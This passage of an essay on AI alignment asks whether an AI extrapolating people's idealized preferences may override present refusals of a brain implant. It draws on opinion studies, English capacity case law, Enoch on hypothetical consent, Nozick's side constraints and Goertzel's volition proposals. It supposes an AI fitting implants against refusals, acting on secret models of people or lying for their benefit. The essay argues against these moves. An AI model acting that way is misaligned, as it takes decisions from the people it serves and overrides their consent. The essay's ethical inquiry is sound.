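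In a 2009 experiment, Dan Kahan and colleagues produced a similar split with much less information. They gave some Americans, but not others, balanced information on the risks and benefits of nanotechnology, which most people then knew little about. People with different cultural outlooks held similar views without the information, but with it individualists tended to become more favourable and egalitarians less so. Dietram Scheufele and colleagues reported in 2017 that Americans who knew more about genome editing were more supportive of using it for treatment but were divided over enhancement. Religious people were less supportive of both. Because this was a survey, it can't show that knowledge caused the division, since people with strong views may read more.

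If facts work this way, an AI that taught Ben and an enthusiast the same things might make them disagree more, even if both reasoned well. Learning that the implant reduces a month's work to an afternoon gives Ben a stronger reason to refuse it, but gives someone who cares only about results a stronger reason to accept it.

Information can also make people less sure. Furrer and colleagues ran a second, smaller experiment on embryo screening with 192 people. Some rated 13 possible concerns, such as eugenics and false expectations, before giving their opinion, and the others rated them afterward.

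| Opinion of embryo screening | Concerns last | Concerns first |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 71.1% | 43.2% |
| Neither | 18.6% | 43.2% |
| Disapprove | 10.3% | 13.7% |

Seeing the concerns first lowered approval by 28 points but raised disapproval by only about 3, mostly because more people were unsure. Furrer and colleagues suggest that people may not have thought of the concerns unprompted, but also that some may have given the answer that seemed socially acceptable.

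Support appears to collapse if we count only approval, but opinion hardly seems to change if we count only disapproval. The order of the material made this much difference even though everyone saw the same list. An AI that extrapolated people's preferences by giving them facts would have to choose an order, and it shouldn't assume that its choice has no effect on the preferences it finds.

The initial figures also probably don't reflect settled opinions. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review of several US surveys, warns that the high approval rates may reflect first reactions to a general idea rather than people's considered views. Refusals may also be first reactions, though someone who has turned down a real offer has probably thought harder than someone answering a questionnaire.

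### From embryos to Ben

A vote on embryo editing is a poor guide to a refusal like Ben's. A juror might oppose editing because the child can't consent, but still accept an implant for themselves. And if 90% of an informed jury voted to legalize implants, Ben could be part of that majority and still not want one.

These studies also involve far less reflection than the extrapolation that CEV calls for. The South African participants talked for about eight hours, and the Ben who reflects for 38 years would have about forty thousand times as long. Someone who doesn't change their mind about enhancement in eight hours still might in 38 years. We also can't assume that a shift after eight hours would continue in the same direction.

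Averages also don't show how many of the people who first refused changed their minds. Suppose 30 out of 100 people want an implant before a course of lectures and 50 want one afterwards. At least 20 of the 70 refusers must have changed their minds, but as many as 50 could have, if all 30 original supporters no longer wanted one. Researchers can find the true number only by tracking each person's answers, and even then they wouldn't know whether Ben would change his mind.

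### An experiment on refusals

A more useful experiment would start with adults who have turned down an enhancement for themselves. No clinic sells Ben's implant, so researchers could begin by offering something already available, such as a free headband meant to improve concentration. They would record each person's reasons for refusing before teaching them anything. Otherwise they couldn't distinguish people like Ana, who have a fact wrong, from people like Ben, who don't.

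The researchers would then randomly assign the refusers to a control group, a group that gets balanced information, or a group that gets the same information and several days to discuss it. Supporters and opponents of enhancement would both check the material, and the researchers would vary its order. They would do the same with people who had accepted the offer, to see whether learning more also leads people to refuse. If balanced material didn't persuade the participants but an AI could, that would be a finding about persuasion, which raises separate problems.

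The groups would have to be much larger than a citizens' jury. Suppose 10% of refusers would change their minds without the information and 20% would with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, the researchers would need about 200 refusers in each group. They should ask everyone again after a month and after a year, and count "unsure" as a separate answer, since a person who moves from no to unsure hasn't agreed to enhancement.

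Researchers should also ask participants who came to accept enhancement whether they would have wanted someone to act on that later acceptance while they were still refusing. A man might be glad he changed his mind about an enhancement headband and still be furious at the idea that someone could have strapped it on him a year earlier.

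## What if the refusal rests on a belief that others think false?

Ana refuses the implant because she believes it causes dementia. She reads all of the clinic's evidence and still thinks the doctors are wrong. An AI could model what Ana would choose if she believed the evidence, find that she would accept the implant, and act on that answer. English doctors may not override a patient's refusal in this way if she is able to decide, even if she will die without treatment. Judges have spent more than thirty years working out which refusals based on mistaken beliefs doctors must respect.

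### The test for being able to refuse

In England and Wales, section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lists four things that people must be able to do in order to make a decision:

- understand the relevant information
- retain it
- use or weigh it in reaching the decision
- communicate the decision.

Someone who can't do one of these lacks capacity, but only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Under section 1, doctors and judges must presume that an adult has capacity until someone proves otherwise. They also can't treat a decision as proof of incapacity merely because it is unwise.

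An adult with capacity has an almost unlimited right to refuse treatment. In the Court of Protection's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), the judge explained that patients don't have to justify a refusal to anyone, and that invading someone's body without consent is a criminal assault, "however well-meaning or therapeutic". In the Court of Appeal's *Re T* (1992), Lord Donaldson held that the right exists whether the patient's reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". So Ben wouldn't even have to mention his love of effort. (The Mental Health Act lets doctors treat a detained patient's mental disorder without consent, but none of our four refusers is detained.)

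Donaldson also wrote that capacity doesn't depend on how intelligent or educated someone is, and that patients need to know only "in broad terms" what a procedure involves. These remarks would matter if a superintelligence applied the test. If the relevant information included everything the AI knew about brains, no human could understand it, so nobody would have the capacity to refuse.

The right covers only refusals. English courts have rejected a right to whatever treatment one requests, as Pattinson notes in *Advance Refusals and the Personal Identity Objection*. So although Ben can refuse an implant, someone who wants one can't make the clinic fit it.

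### Refusing an amputation

A patient can have serious delusions and still be able to refuse treatment. C was a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. His delusions included the belief that he was "a great doctor", according to The Conversation's *Meet the man who gave you the right to say no*. In September 1993 he developed gangrene in his foot, and a surgeon advised amputating the leg below the knee. Doctors gave him a 15% chance of surviving without the operation, The Independent reported, but C said he would rather die with two feet than live with one.

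C agreed to less drastic treatment and improved, but 4PB's *Re C (Refusal of Medical Treatment)* records that the hospital wouldn't promise not to amputate later. Mr Justice Thorpe therefore granted an injunction against any amputation, now or in the future, without C's written consent. Thorpe accepted that schizophrenia impaired C's general capacity, but found that C understood the nature, purpose and effects of the amputation.

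A delusion about the illness itself can prevent a patient from understanding the decision. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Unwanted amputation and its likely aftermath* (2020) describes a Mr Smith who, like C, had schizophrenia and a blackened foot. He believed that his former neighbour was causing the symptoms with a gadget, so he could not understand why anyone was proposing an operation. C's belief that he was a great doctor did not stop him from understanding what would happen if he kept his leg.

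American courts faced a similar pair of cases in 1978. In *Lane v. Candura*, a Massachusetts court upheld a 77-year-old widow's refusal to have her gangrenous leg amputated. She understood that she would probably die, and the judges held that an irrational decision didn't make her incompetent. In the other case, a Tennessee court let officials consent to surgery for Mary Northern, a 72-year-old with gangrene in both feet. The judges found her intelligent and lucid, but she wouldn't accept that her feet were gangrenous, and she wanted both to live and to keep them.

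A judge who followed the Tennessee court's reasoning might take the decision about the implant away from Ana, because she too rejects a medical fact that her choice depends on. English judges reasoned in much the same way for some years.

### Not believing the doctors

Sudiksha Thirumalesh was 19 and had a rare, incurable mitochondrial disease. She had spent nearly a year in intensive care, fully conscious but dependent on a ventilator. Her doctors said she was dying and wanted to move her to palliative care. She refused to accept that death was close. She said she wanted to "die trying to live", and hoped to travel to North America for an experimental treatment.

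The Court of Appeal's *Thirumalesh Chellamal Hemachandran v Sudiksha Thirumalesh (Deceased)* (2024) records that two psychiatrists examined her and both concluded she had capacity. One had at first concluded the opposite. She had refused to speak to him, so he had relied on her age and on research into the effects of long stays in intensive care. He changed his mind after meeting her. An AI that makes predictions about a person from data about similar people could make the same mistake, though a superintelligence should make it less often.

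In August 2023 the trial judge disagreed with both psychiatrists. She held that Thirumalesh couldn't use or weigh the doctors' information because Thirumalesh didn't believe it. Thirumalesh died 35 days later, and the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in July 2024. Lady Justice King held that the Act doesn't require belief. Disbelief may be a sign that a patient can't understand or weigh the facts, but it doesn't prove it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, whose author acted for the charity Mind in the appeal, traces the trial judge's error to a 2007 ruling. In that ruling, another judge wrote that nobody understands information they don't believe, and cited a 1997 case that doesn't support this.

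The Court of Appeal restored the presumption that Thirumalesh had capacity, partly because the trial judge hadn't given good enough reasons for rejecting the experts' unanimous view. It didn't decide whether she would have passed the test if the judge had applied it correctly. A later Court of Protection decision, *CT v Lambeth* (2025), is "in many ways the companion piece" to this ruling, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures* (2025).

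Practical Ethics' *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors* (2024) defends Thirumalesh by arguing that her beliefs came from her desire to survive and so expressed her autonomy. This isn't very convincing as a general argument, because wishful thinking also comes from people's desires and often leads them to choose badly. A better argument is that if patients had to believe their doctors before they could refuse treatment, they would lose the right to refuse whenever they disagreed about the facts.

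Ana would probably pass the English test. She can repeat what the clinic told her, explain what would follow if it were true, and say why she doubts it. If she doubts it because she distrusts a company that profits from selling implants, she is more like Thirumalesh, whose beliefs one of the psychiatrists called false but understandable because people she loved and trusted shared them. If Ana thought instead that the clinic's doctors were puppets controlled by her neighbour, her case would be closer to Mr Smith's.

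### A fear that stops someone deciding

In the 1997 case, *Re MB*, a 23-year-old woman whose baby was lying feet first agreed to a caesarean but refused the anaesthetic injection because she had a phobia of needles. According to BMJ's *Appeal court rules against compulsory caesarean sections*, her doctors persuaded her to accept anaesthetic through a mask, but she panicked when she saw it. Late that night, the Court of Appeal ruled that the operation could go ahead.

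The judges ruled against MB because her fear of needles had temporarily left her unable to decide, not because of the danger to the baby. The Independent's *Law Report* (1997) explains that a court has no power to override a competent woman's refusal, even if she or her child might die. In the end MB consented, and Casemine records that the child was healthy.

Dev's fear of surgery seems similar, but MB had already agreed to the operation, and panic was stopping her from having something she wanted. Dev has never wanted the implant, even though he wishes he weren't afraid. He is also able to decide, so he can count his fear as one reason for refusing. His case would start to look like MB's only if he panicked whenever anyone mentioned the implant and couldn't consider it at all.

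Even then, the clinic couldn't simply operate. When patients lack capacity, doctors must act in their best interests, and their wishes still count. In the *Wye Valley* case, a 73-year-old man refused to have his foot amputated, and his doctors would have had to sedate him to overcome his resistance. Stowe Family Law's *Court refuses lifesaving amputation for 73 year-old* (2015) reports that the judge thought the missing foot would be "a continual reminder that his wishes were not respected". He ruled that forcing the operation wasn't in the man's best interests, although it might have saved his life. It would be harder still to justify sedating Dev, who is healthy, to give him a faster memory.

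### Whose decision is it?

The woman in *Re T* was about 20 and 34 weeks pregnant when she went into hospital with pneumonia after a road accident. Her mother was a devout Jehovah's Witness, whose faith forbids blood transfusions, but T had never been baptised. She twice told staff, unprompted, that she didn't want a transfusion, each time soon after being alone with her mother. When she asked a doctor about alternatives, he told her that other fluids were available, though they carried oxygen less well. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her. Her baby was stillborn, and she became critically ill and unconscious. Her father and her boyfriend asked a court to allow a transfusion.

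The trial judge thought that T had made up her own mind, but hadn't meant to refuse blood if she would otherwise die. The Court of Appeal also allowed the transfusion, but two of its three judges saw ample evidence that her mother's influence had made the refusal invalid. Donaldson said that others may persuade a patient very strongly, so long as the decision remains the patient's own. He asked whether a patient means what she says or is only saying it "for a quiet life", and added that people who are tired, in pain or depressed find it harder to resist. Lord Justice Staughton, the third judge, said he couldn't give a more precise test for when influence becomes undue.

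This is a reasonable way to examine Chloe's refusal. Her refusal can still be her own even if her minister has argued against the implant for years. But if she is frightened and repeats what her mother has just told her, she may not have decided anything. The judges applied the same standard to consent, so if Chloe's enhanced colleagues wore her down until she agreed to the implant, her consent could also be invalid. An AI could put the same pressure on her, which makes AI persuasion a problem in its own right.

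Rosa Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness living in Spain, was much more settled in her faith than T. In 2017 she registered an advance directive, a document stating which treatments she would refuse if she became unable to decide. Hers ruled out transfusions even to save her life. The following June she was bleeding badly and again refused blood, in writing, at her local hospital. She agreed to transfer to a hospital in Madrid known for treating patients without transfusions.

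While Pindo Mulla was in the ambulance, the Madrid doctors faxed a judge. They reported that she had refused all types of treatment and had done so only verbally. Neither claim was true. Within an hour, the judge authorised whatever treatment was necessary to save her life. Nobody told her about the decision, and surgeons operated and gave her blood.

In *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), all 17 judges of the European Court of Human Rights found that Spain had violated Pindo Mulla's right to respect for private life, read in light of her freedom of religion, and awarded her €12,000 in damages. They accepted that the doctors had saved her life. The Spanish government had argued that some patients change their minds once they realise they may die. The judges replied that the right to decide includes "the freedom to change one's decision as much as to maintain it".

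The European judges also allowed doctors to treat a patient whose life is in danger if they have reasonable doubts about whether a refusal is free, informed, specific and current, and can't resolve those doubts by reasonable efforts. But the judges didn't consider whether Pindo Mulla had correctly understood the biblical command to "abstain from blood". A court that treated Chloe in the same way would ask whether she really held her belief, but wouldn't rule on the copyist's mistake.

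### What the patient would have decided

The English judge Donaldson wrote in *Re T* that doctors can't override an unconscious patient's refusal just because they think he would have changed his mind, since that would be "simply to deny his right of decision". They may ask only what he meant the refusal to cover. For example, a patient might refuse blood because he assumes there is an effective alternative. If there turns out to be none, the refusal no longer applies.

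Donaldson summarised this by saying that a refusal is "vitiated if it is based upon false assumptions". He was discussing patients who could no longer answer for themselves. Ana falsely assumes that the implant causes dementia, so his words taken alone would seem to defeat her refusal, but she is awake and the clinic can ask her again. Even if her refusal were void, the clinic would still need her consent.

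The Mental Capacity Act comes a little closer to extrapolation. Pattinson explains that an advance refusal doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances have arisen that the patient didn't foresee and that would have changed the decision. Like CEV, this rule depends on a choice the patient never made. But it applies only to patients who have lost capacity, and the choice is the one they would have made in particular circumstances, not the one they would have made if they were wiser. If the refusal doesn't apply, doctors act in the patient's best interests, and what the patient would have wanted is only one consideration.

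One of Pattinson's hypothetical patients is Evan, a vegan who refuses in advance to have an animal heart valve. After a brain injury, the patient has lost Evan's memories, lives as a woman called Eve, eats meat and wants the animal valve. Under English law her present decision prevails, and no court would ask whether she is still the same person as Evan. Similarly, an idealized Ben could not override the actual Ben's decision by saying "I am you", as long as the actual Ben could decide for himself.

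CEV handles false beliefs differently. Under "knew more", the AI gives the extrapolated Ana the truth about dementia and then consults her. But the actual Ana already has the clinic's evidence, so the AI has to make its model of her believe that evidence, which may mean changing whom she trusts. The trial judge in the Thirumalesh case had treated understanding a fact as if it required believing it. The Court of Appeal separated the two, but "knew more" again requires belief, since people can't know something they don't believe.

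The Act instead requires doctors to give Ana information and any practicable help she needs to understand it. They may try to persuade her and may invite her back next year. If she still says no, they leave her alone.

This seems a better way to treat Ana even if the AI's prediction is correct. If a short conversation would convince her, the AI can talk to her and get her actual consent. It needs her hypothetical consent only if she would still refuse after an honest explanation, and in that case the version of her that the AI predicts would consent differs from her in more than one fact. The exception is an emergency in which nobody can ask her, but Ana is healthy and her memory upgrade can wait.

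An AI could also add the historians' evidence about the copyist to its model of Chloe. Doctors could tell Chloe herself about the evidence, but they couldn't decide for her that it released her from the ban.

Correcting the belief might not change the answer. An AI could model a Thirumalesh who accepted that she was dying and find that she still wanted to spend her last weeks trying to live.

### Would a better judge change the rule?

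Courts protect refusals partly because doctors and judges make mistakes. In *Re T*, a doctor told the trial judge by telephone that T hadn't been fully rational, but testified two days later that she had been able to understand what she was signing. A superintelligence could make fewer errors of this kind.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 refusers would accept the implant if they believed the facts. A panel of human assessors identifies 90% of those 20, but also wrongly picks out 10% of the other 80. If the panel overrode everyone it picked out, it would override 26 people, 8 of them by mistake. An AI that was right 99% of the time about each group would override about 21 people, fewer than one of them by mistake. Someone who objects to overriding Ana only because of the risk of error would have a much weaker objection to the AI doing it.

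But even the 20 people the AI had classified correctly would have said no. Better predictions would also remove only part of what the European Court objected to in Spain. Its judges criticised the missing information, which a superintelligence might well have found, but they also objected that the decision had passed from Pindo Mulla to her doctors "without her knowing it". An AI that secretly used a perfect model of her would still have taken the decision away from her.

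Abuse is harder to assess. A well-designed AI might be less corruptible than a doctor or a relative, but patients would have no easy way to check. In *Re T*, Donaldson told hospitals to ask a court when they had serious doubts about a life-threatening refusal, so that someone other than the treating doctor would decide. If one AI assessed Ana's capacity, predicted her informed answer and carried out the operation, she would have nobody else to appeal to.

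Refusing an enhancement also risks less than refusing life-saving treatment, which is a reason to respect the refusal. C risked death by keeping his leg, while Ana and Ben will stay healthy without the implant. Donaldson held that more serious decisions require greater capacity, so refusing the implant should require less capacity than refusing a life-saving operation. When doctors can't tell whether a refusal is valid, they give life-saving treatment because the patient could otherwise die. That reason doesn't apply to a faster memory, so in doubtful cases the clinic should not insert the implant.

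An anti-ageing treatment would be harder to dismiss as a mere convenience, because someone could eventually die from refusing it. But people who refused would usually have decades to reconsider, and courts already honour refusals that may lead to a patient's death within days.

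## Could a present refusal be given a veto?

Doctors in England need Ana's own consent before they operate on her. An AI might treat its prediction of her informed answer as consent and not wait for hers. Before we ask how designers could prevent this, we need to know whether consent that someone would have given can ever replace consent they are withholding.

### Consent that nobody gave

Appeals to hypothetical consent are common, and Enoch (2017) begins *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* with three examples. A doctor gives blood to an unconscious patient because she would have agreed to it. Some philosophers defend the state's authority over people who never accepted it by arguing that those people would have accepted it if they had been rational. And you might hold a stranger back from an unstable bridge, when you share no language in which to warn him, because he would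 turn round if he knew the danger. The bridge example is the closest to overriding Ana's refusal, since the stranger is also refusing at the time.

One objection is that consent is a power, and a power has an effect only when someone uses it. If you are thirsty and there is no water, it doesn't help that there would have been water in other circumstances. Similarly, if Ben hasn't consented to the implant, it is unclear why it should matter that he would have consented with a different mind.

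Another objection is that hypothetical consent does no work of its own. Enoch calls this the Transitivity Argument. Applied to Ben, it goes like this:

1. The AI may fit the implant because the idealized Ben would consent to it.
2. The idealized Ben would consent because of certain reasons, such as the good that faster thinking would do.
3. If A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
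4. So the AI may fit the implant because of the good that faster thinking would do.
5. So Ben's hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification.

If this is right, an AI that cites the yes an idealized Ben would give is only claiming that the implant would be good for him. It should then have to defend that claim without presenting it as Ben's own decision.

Enoch accepts the argument as far as step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If each would have the same effect on a living thing, solubility explains the effect better than any one structure does. Similarly, the unconscious patient might have agreed to the transfusion because she feared death, loved life, trusted doctors or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If doctors may treat her whatever her reason would have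 been, then her hypothetical consent is what matters.

This answer works better for some idealizations than others. We don't need to know why the stranger would stay off the bridge if he knew its condition. But Enoch suspects that when we ask what someone would accept if they were rational, we may already be asking what there is good reason to accept, in which case the person's consent again plays no role. So an AI's claim about Ana, who would only have to believe a fact, is better supported than its claim about a wiser Ben.

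Even for Ana, though, Enoch has shown only that hypothetical consent could matter. She still hasn't used her power to consent. To answer that objection, he asks why we want people's actual consent.

### Five patients

Enoch imagines five patients who need a blood transfusion to survive. Two are Christian Scientists, who rely on prayer for healing and whose faith, in his example, forbids the transfusion. Another two are terrified of needles. In each pair, one patient is awake and refuses, while the other is unconscious but would refuse if awake. The fifth patient is unconscious and would happily accept.

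| Patient | Refusing now? | Against a deep commitment? | May doctors give blood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Scientist, awake | Yes | Yes | Enoch is unsure |
| Afraid of needles, awake | Yes | No | Unsure, but less troubling |
| Christian Scientist, unconscious | No | Yes | Unsure |
| Afraid of needles, unconscious | No | No | Yes |
| No objection, unconscious | No | No | Yes |

Enoch is confident that faith makes a moral difference here that fear doesn't, and he tries several explanations. The difference can't be in what the patients would say if they were awake, because both would refuse. It can't be in what they would accept if they were rational, because we can stipulate that rationality would remove both the fear and the faith. It also can't be in how they would feel later, because a Christian Scientist might be content after a transfusion if her religion forbids receiving blood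 but doesn't regard having received it as bad.

An AI that extrapolated preferences could easily rely on improved reasoning or later approval, and it would then treat refusals based on faith and on phobia alike. Enoch thinks they differ in how deep the refusal goes. The anxious patient may regard his fear as something to overcome, while the Christian Scientist identifies with her faith. Enoch explains this difference partly with Frankfurt's idea of wanting to have the desires one has. On this view, giving her blood is a kind of "assault on the self", even if she is unconscious, and giving it to him is not.

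Enoch concludes that two values are at stake when we ask for consent. Nonalienation is living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the last say. A choice can involve sovereignty without involving nonalienation. Enoch's daughter, worried about his health, sometimes won't pass him the salt at dinner. No deep commitment of his depends on salt, but if he insists and she still refuses, she fails to respect a decision that is his to make.

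Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation, because it can reveal what a person is really committed to, but it can't serve sovereignty. If the decision about the salt is his, it doesn't matter that he would have decided otherwise under better conditions. Enoch allows that sovereignty may involve a little interpretation. For example, correcting what seems to be a slip in a composer's score might respect her authority over the music. But if she is present and insists that it isn't a mistake, changing it can't be a way of respecting her authority.

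An idealized yes would therefore carry some weight in Dev's case. If he would accept the implant once he lost a fear he already disowns, fitting it would go against that fear but not against anything he stands for. That makes overriding him less bad than overriding Ben or Chloe, whose refusals are protected both because the decision is theirs to make and because it expresses what they care about most.

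Ana's case is closer to Dev's. She wants to keep her mind in good order, and the implant would do that, so an informed yes might fit her deepest commitments quite well. But Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev are all awake and have said no. Whatever their idealized selves would say, an AI that fitted the implants would take the final decision away from all four.

The bridge isn't a good precedent for overriding Ana. The stranger is in danger now, and nobody can tell him why until the interpreter arrives. Holding him back for a few minutes lets him hear the explanation and then decide for himself. Fitting Ana's implant would make her decision for her, even though the clinic had already explained everything in a language she understands.

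Enoch mentions a further complication in a footnote and credits it to the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. An absent colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent it if you simply took it. An AI should therefore ask specifically whether the idealized Ben would want someone to fit the implant *while the actual Ben was refusing it*. He might say no even if he were enthusiastic about fast minds.

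Enoch thinks our deepest commitments very plausibly rule out sex without actual consent, because they include having the last say about sex. He is much less sure that they rule out other intrusions on the body without actual consent. So extrapolation might lead an AI to respect refusals, but only from people whose idealized selves happened to care about sovereignty.

Enoch doesn't say what doctors or anyone else should do all things considered. He leaves open that saving a life might justify giving a transfusion to a conscious patient who refuses it. His argument establishes that there is a moral reason against overriding someone that idealized consent can't cancel, but not that this reason always outweighs the benefit. He also warns that we may not want the state to diagnose which of its citizens' commitments are deep, and an AI that gave Ben's refusal more weight than Dev's would have to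 make the same kind of diagnosis.

### A price or a limit

Designers who accept that there is a reason against overriding a refusal can build that reason into an AI in two ways. They can have the AI weigh it against the benefits of overriding, so that a large enough benefit wins, or they can make it a limit on what the AI may do. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended limits of this kind, which he called side constraints, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people have rights that restrict how others may pursue even good goals, because people are not merely means to those goals.

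Let G be the total good an action does and N the number of refusals it overrides. A penalty rule tells the AI to choose the action with the highest value of

G − 60N

A side constraint tells it to choose the action with the highest G from among those where N = 0.

Suppose the AI estimates that the implant would do Ben 100 units of good. Under the penalty rule, fitting it scores 100 − 60 = 40 and leaving him alone scores 0, so the AI overrides him. Raising the penalty to 150 would protect him in this case, but the AI would still override him if it estimated a gain of 151. Under the side constraint, the AI leaves him alone whether the gain is 100 or 10,000.

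The penalty protects people least when the AI expects the largest gains from enhancing them. The AI itself estimates those gains, and a superintelligence might reasonably think that minds far beyond ours are enormously valuable, so no fixed penalty is sure to be large enough. A penalty is still better than nothing, because it would protect Ben from trivial improvements and give the AI a reason to try persuasion first.

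The gains don't have to be Ben's own. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It says that, if everyone including the AI satisfies certain standard axioms of rational choice, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the AI's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

In a sum like this with equal weights, a gain of 0.1 to each of a thousand other people adds up to 100 and outweighs a loss of 60 to Ben. Giving Ben a larger weight would only raise the number of people needed to outweigh his loss. A veto therefore has to be a restriction, separate from the weights, on what the AI may do to increase the sum.

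Nozick also distinguished a side constraint from the goal of minimizing violations. Imagine that kidnappers will force implants on five people unless the AI forces one on Ben. If N counts everybody's violations, the penalty is 300 if the AI leaves Ben alone and 60 if it operates on him, so under the penalty rule it should operate. A side constraint applies to what the AI itself does, so the AI would have to leave Ben alone and look for another way to stop the kidnappers. This makes Ben's refusal a stronger veto, because others can't cancel it by making threats. Some people will find the constraint perverse, because more people end up with implants they refused if the AI can't find another way.

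Nozick left open whether side constraints hold even when breaking one would prevent a catastrophe. Designers would also have to decide how much risk of overriding a refusal to allow. Almost anything a powerful AI does carries a tiny chance that it will alter someone who has refused, perhaps because of a mix-up in hospital records. If the constraint ruled out any such chance, the AI could do almost nothing. If it allowed a risk of one in a million per action, a billion actions at that risk would still override about a thousand refusals.

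Kazeev and Phan use the same distinction in their 2026 proposal. Their AI tries to solve the user's actual problem, which they call competence, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. If it can't find such a solution, it declines the request. They treat honesty as a limit so that the AI doesn't weigh a lie against its benefits. Exaggerating a treatment's prospects can make patients stick to it, for example, so an AI that aimed only at results would learn to deceive people for their own good. Their AI would not lie even if it concluded that idealized humanity would approve, whereas an AI following CEV might.

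This floor, as Kazeev and Phan call it, would stop an AI from telling Ana that the implant was a vaccine, but it doesn't include a person's refusal. Lawfulness would protect her wherever surgery without consent is a crime, though perhaps not after a legislature had made implants compulsory. Kazeev and Phan also relax the floor slightly in practice. They concede that people would abandon an assistant that lectured them whenever they wanted a sales pitch, so they allow it to draft one-sided persuasion but not to fabricate a testimonial. A veto for Ben would have to be added to the floor, with an equally clear statement of what the AI may never do to him.

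### What people might refuse

The scope of the veto also matters. The four refusers have turned down an implant, but Chloe might object much earlier, when the AI starts to build a model of her. One good reason for concern, which Yudkowsky considers, is that a sufficiently detailed simulation of somebody might itself be a person. He would require the simulations not to be sentient, though this could limit how well the AI predicts individuals. Someone with a veto over being modelled could rule out any detailed simulation of themselves.

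A veto on being modelled would be hard to define and harder to check. Any assistant that guesses when Chloe would like her tea has modelled her slightly, and an AI could predict a good deal about her from data on other people. She would also have no way to inspect the AI to see whether it had complied. And the veto wouldn't protect her from an implant, since an AI could decide that everyone should have one without modelling her.

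Ben might accept a model but object to particular idealizing steps. He could agree to more facts and 38 years of reflection but rule out extra neurons. If the AI uses the model only to give advice, this veto harms no one else, and Ben may trust the advice more because he set the conditions. But people can also use a veto to avoid correction, as Ana would if she excluded the evidence on dementia.

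The most important veto for all four is the one over changes to one's own body and mind, and it works without the others. An AI could model Ben in any way, find that every version of him wanted the implant, and still have to wait for him to ask for it. It could tell him what it had found if he wanted to know. It is also fairly easy to check whether this veto has been respected, since he would usually notice an operation.

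A veto over shared surroundings, however, would give each person power over everybody else. Ben could use it to keep enhanced people out of his town, or to stop an AI from changing the background rule that people age. It would also make large-scale agreement almost impossible. If each of 8 billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of vetoing a proposal, we would expect about eight vetoes, and the chance of getting none would be about 1 in 3,000 (e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003). Designers would need a way to settle disagreements about shared surroundings that doesn't let one person block everything.

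Letting people opt out can sometimes turn a shared change, such as an end to ageing, into a personal one. But if an AI released an anti-ageing agent into the air, Ben could protect his body only by vetoing the whole plan. An AI that has to respect personal vetoes should therefore choose methods that let people opt out.

### Agreement among actual people

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel looked for an alternative to CEV closer to the views people already have. In his blog post *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), he rewrites Yudkowsky's story about Fred so that Fred wants to marry Susie rather than kill Steve. An AI finds that Fred is drawn to Susie because she reminds him of his mother, predicts that he would later be disgusted with himself, and leaves the marriage out of his volition. Goertzel would be very wary of a machine that told him "it's what you really want, you just don't know it."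 He also thinks that part of what makes Fred human is working such things out for himself, and that an AI takes this away if it arranges Fred's world around the answer.

Goertzel therefore uses the word "volition" for what people actually choose. His AI would search for a set of goals and beliefs that is consistent, simple, well supported by evidence and, on average, similar to those people hold. He wants the AI to favor true beliefs, but not always over what people want. This might give Ana a little more protection than CEV does.

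He also has a technical reason to stay close to people's present views. In experiments with a reasoning program, he found that fixing inconsistent beliefs one at a time sometimes led to a very different set of beliefs, even when there was a consistent set much closer to the original. Idealizing Ben's beliefs and values in this way might take him far from his present ones for no good reason.

However, an average gives nobody a veto. Suppose ten people place themselves on a scale from 0 (no implants without asking) to 1 (implants for anyone who would benefit). Ben is at 0 and the other nine are at 1. The compromise that minimizes the total distance from all ten is at 1, and the one that minimizes the total squared distance is at 0.9. Even if designers minimize the distance from whoever is furthest away, the compromise is at 0.5. Goertzel admits that designers would have to choose the kind of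 average and many other settings, and that different choices could give different answers.

Goertzel then replaced the average with something much nearer a veto, coherent blended volition, which he and Pitt introduced in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). The new name was meant to keep people from confusing aggregation with averaging, according to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*. A blend combines the most important parts of different views into a new whole, as people do when they combine two ideas into a third. Everyone whose views go into it has to agree that it includes enough of their own contribution. People would also guide the process together, using tools such as the internet, whereas in CEV software does this.

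Ben could protect himself by withholding his agreement. He might accept a blend that encouraged enhancement if it allowed implants only for people who asked for them. But someone who wanted implants for everyone could reject the same blend because it let Ben stay as he is. Since the AI's goals would shape surroundings that everyone shares, a veto over those goals gives Ben's opponents as much power as it gives him. If no blend satisfied everyone, the outcome would depend on what happened without an agreement, and the people who liked that outcome best would have the least reason to compromise.

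Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want people to agree on standards for AI, but they propose separate norms for separate roles rather than one set of goals for every system. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. When a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the person make an informed choice and respects their autonomy, without pretending to know which option is better or trying to optimize their life. Ben would like an AI to treat him this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, which might seem to threaten Dev, but they rule out manipulating or restricting people in the process.

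Some of these norms could include vetoes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users would enjoy an AI that could generate copyrighted stories. Adding up preferences would favour the users, but we might let copyright holders block this out of respect for their claims. If a writer can have a veto over copies of a story, Ben has at least as good a claim to a veto over changes to his own brain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that people who disagree can each run their own AI for their own goals where it has little effect on outsiders. Ben and an enthusiast for implants could then use different assistants and leave each other alone.

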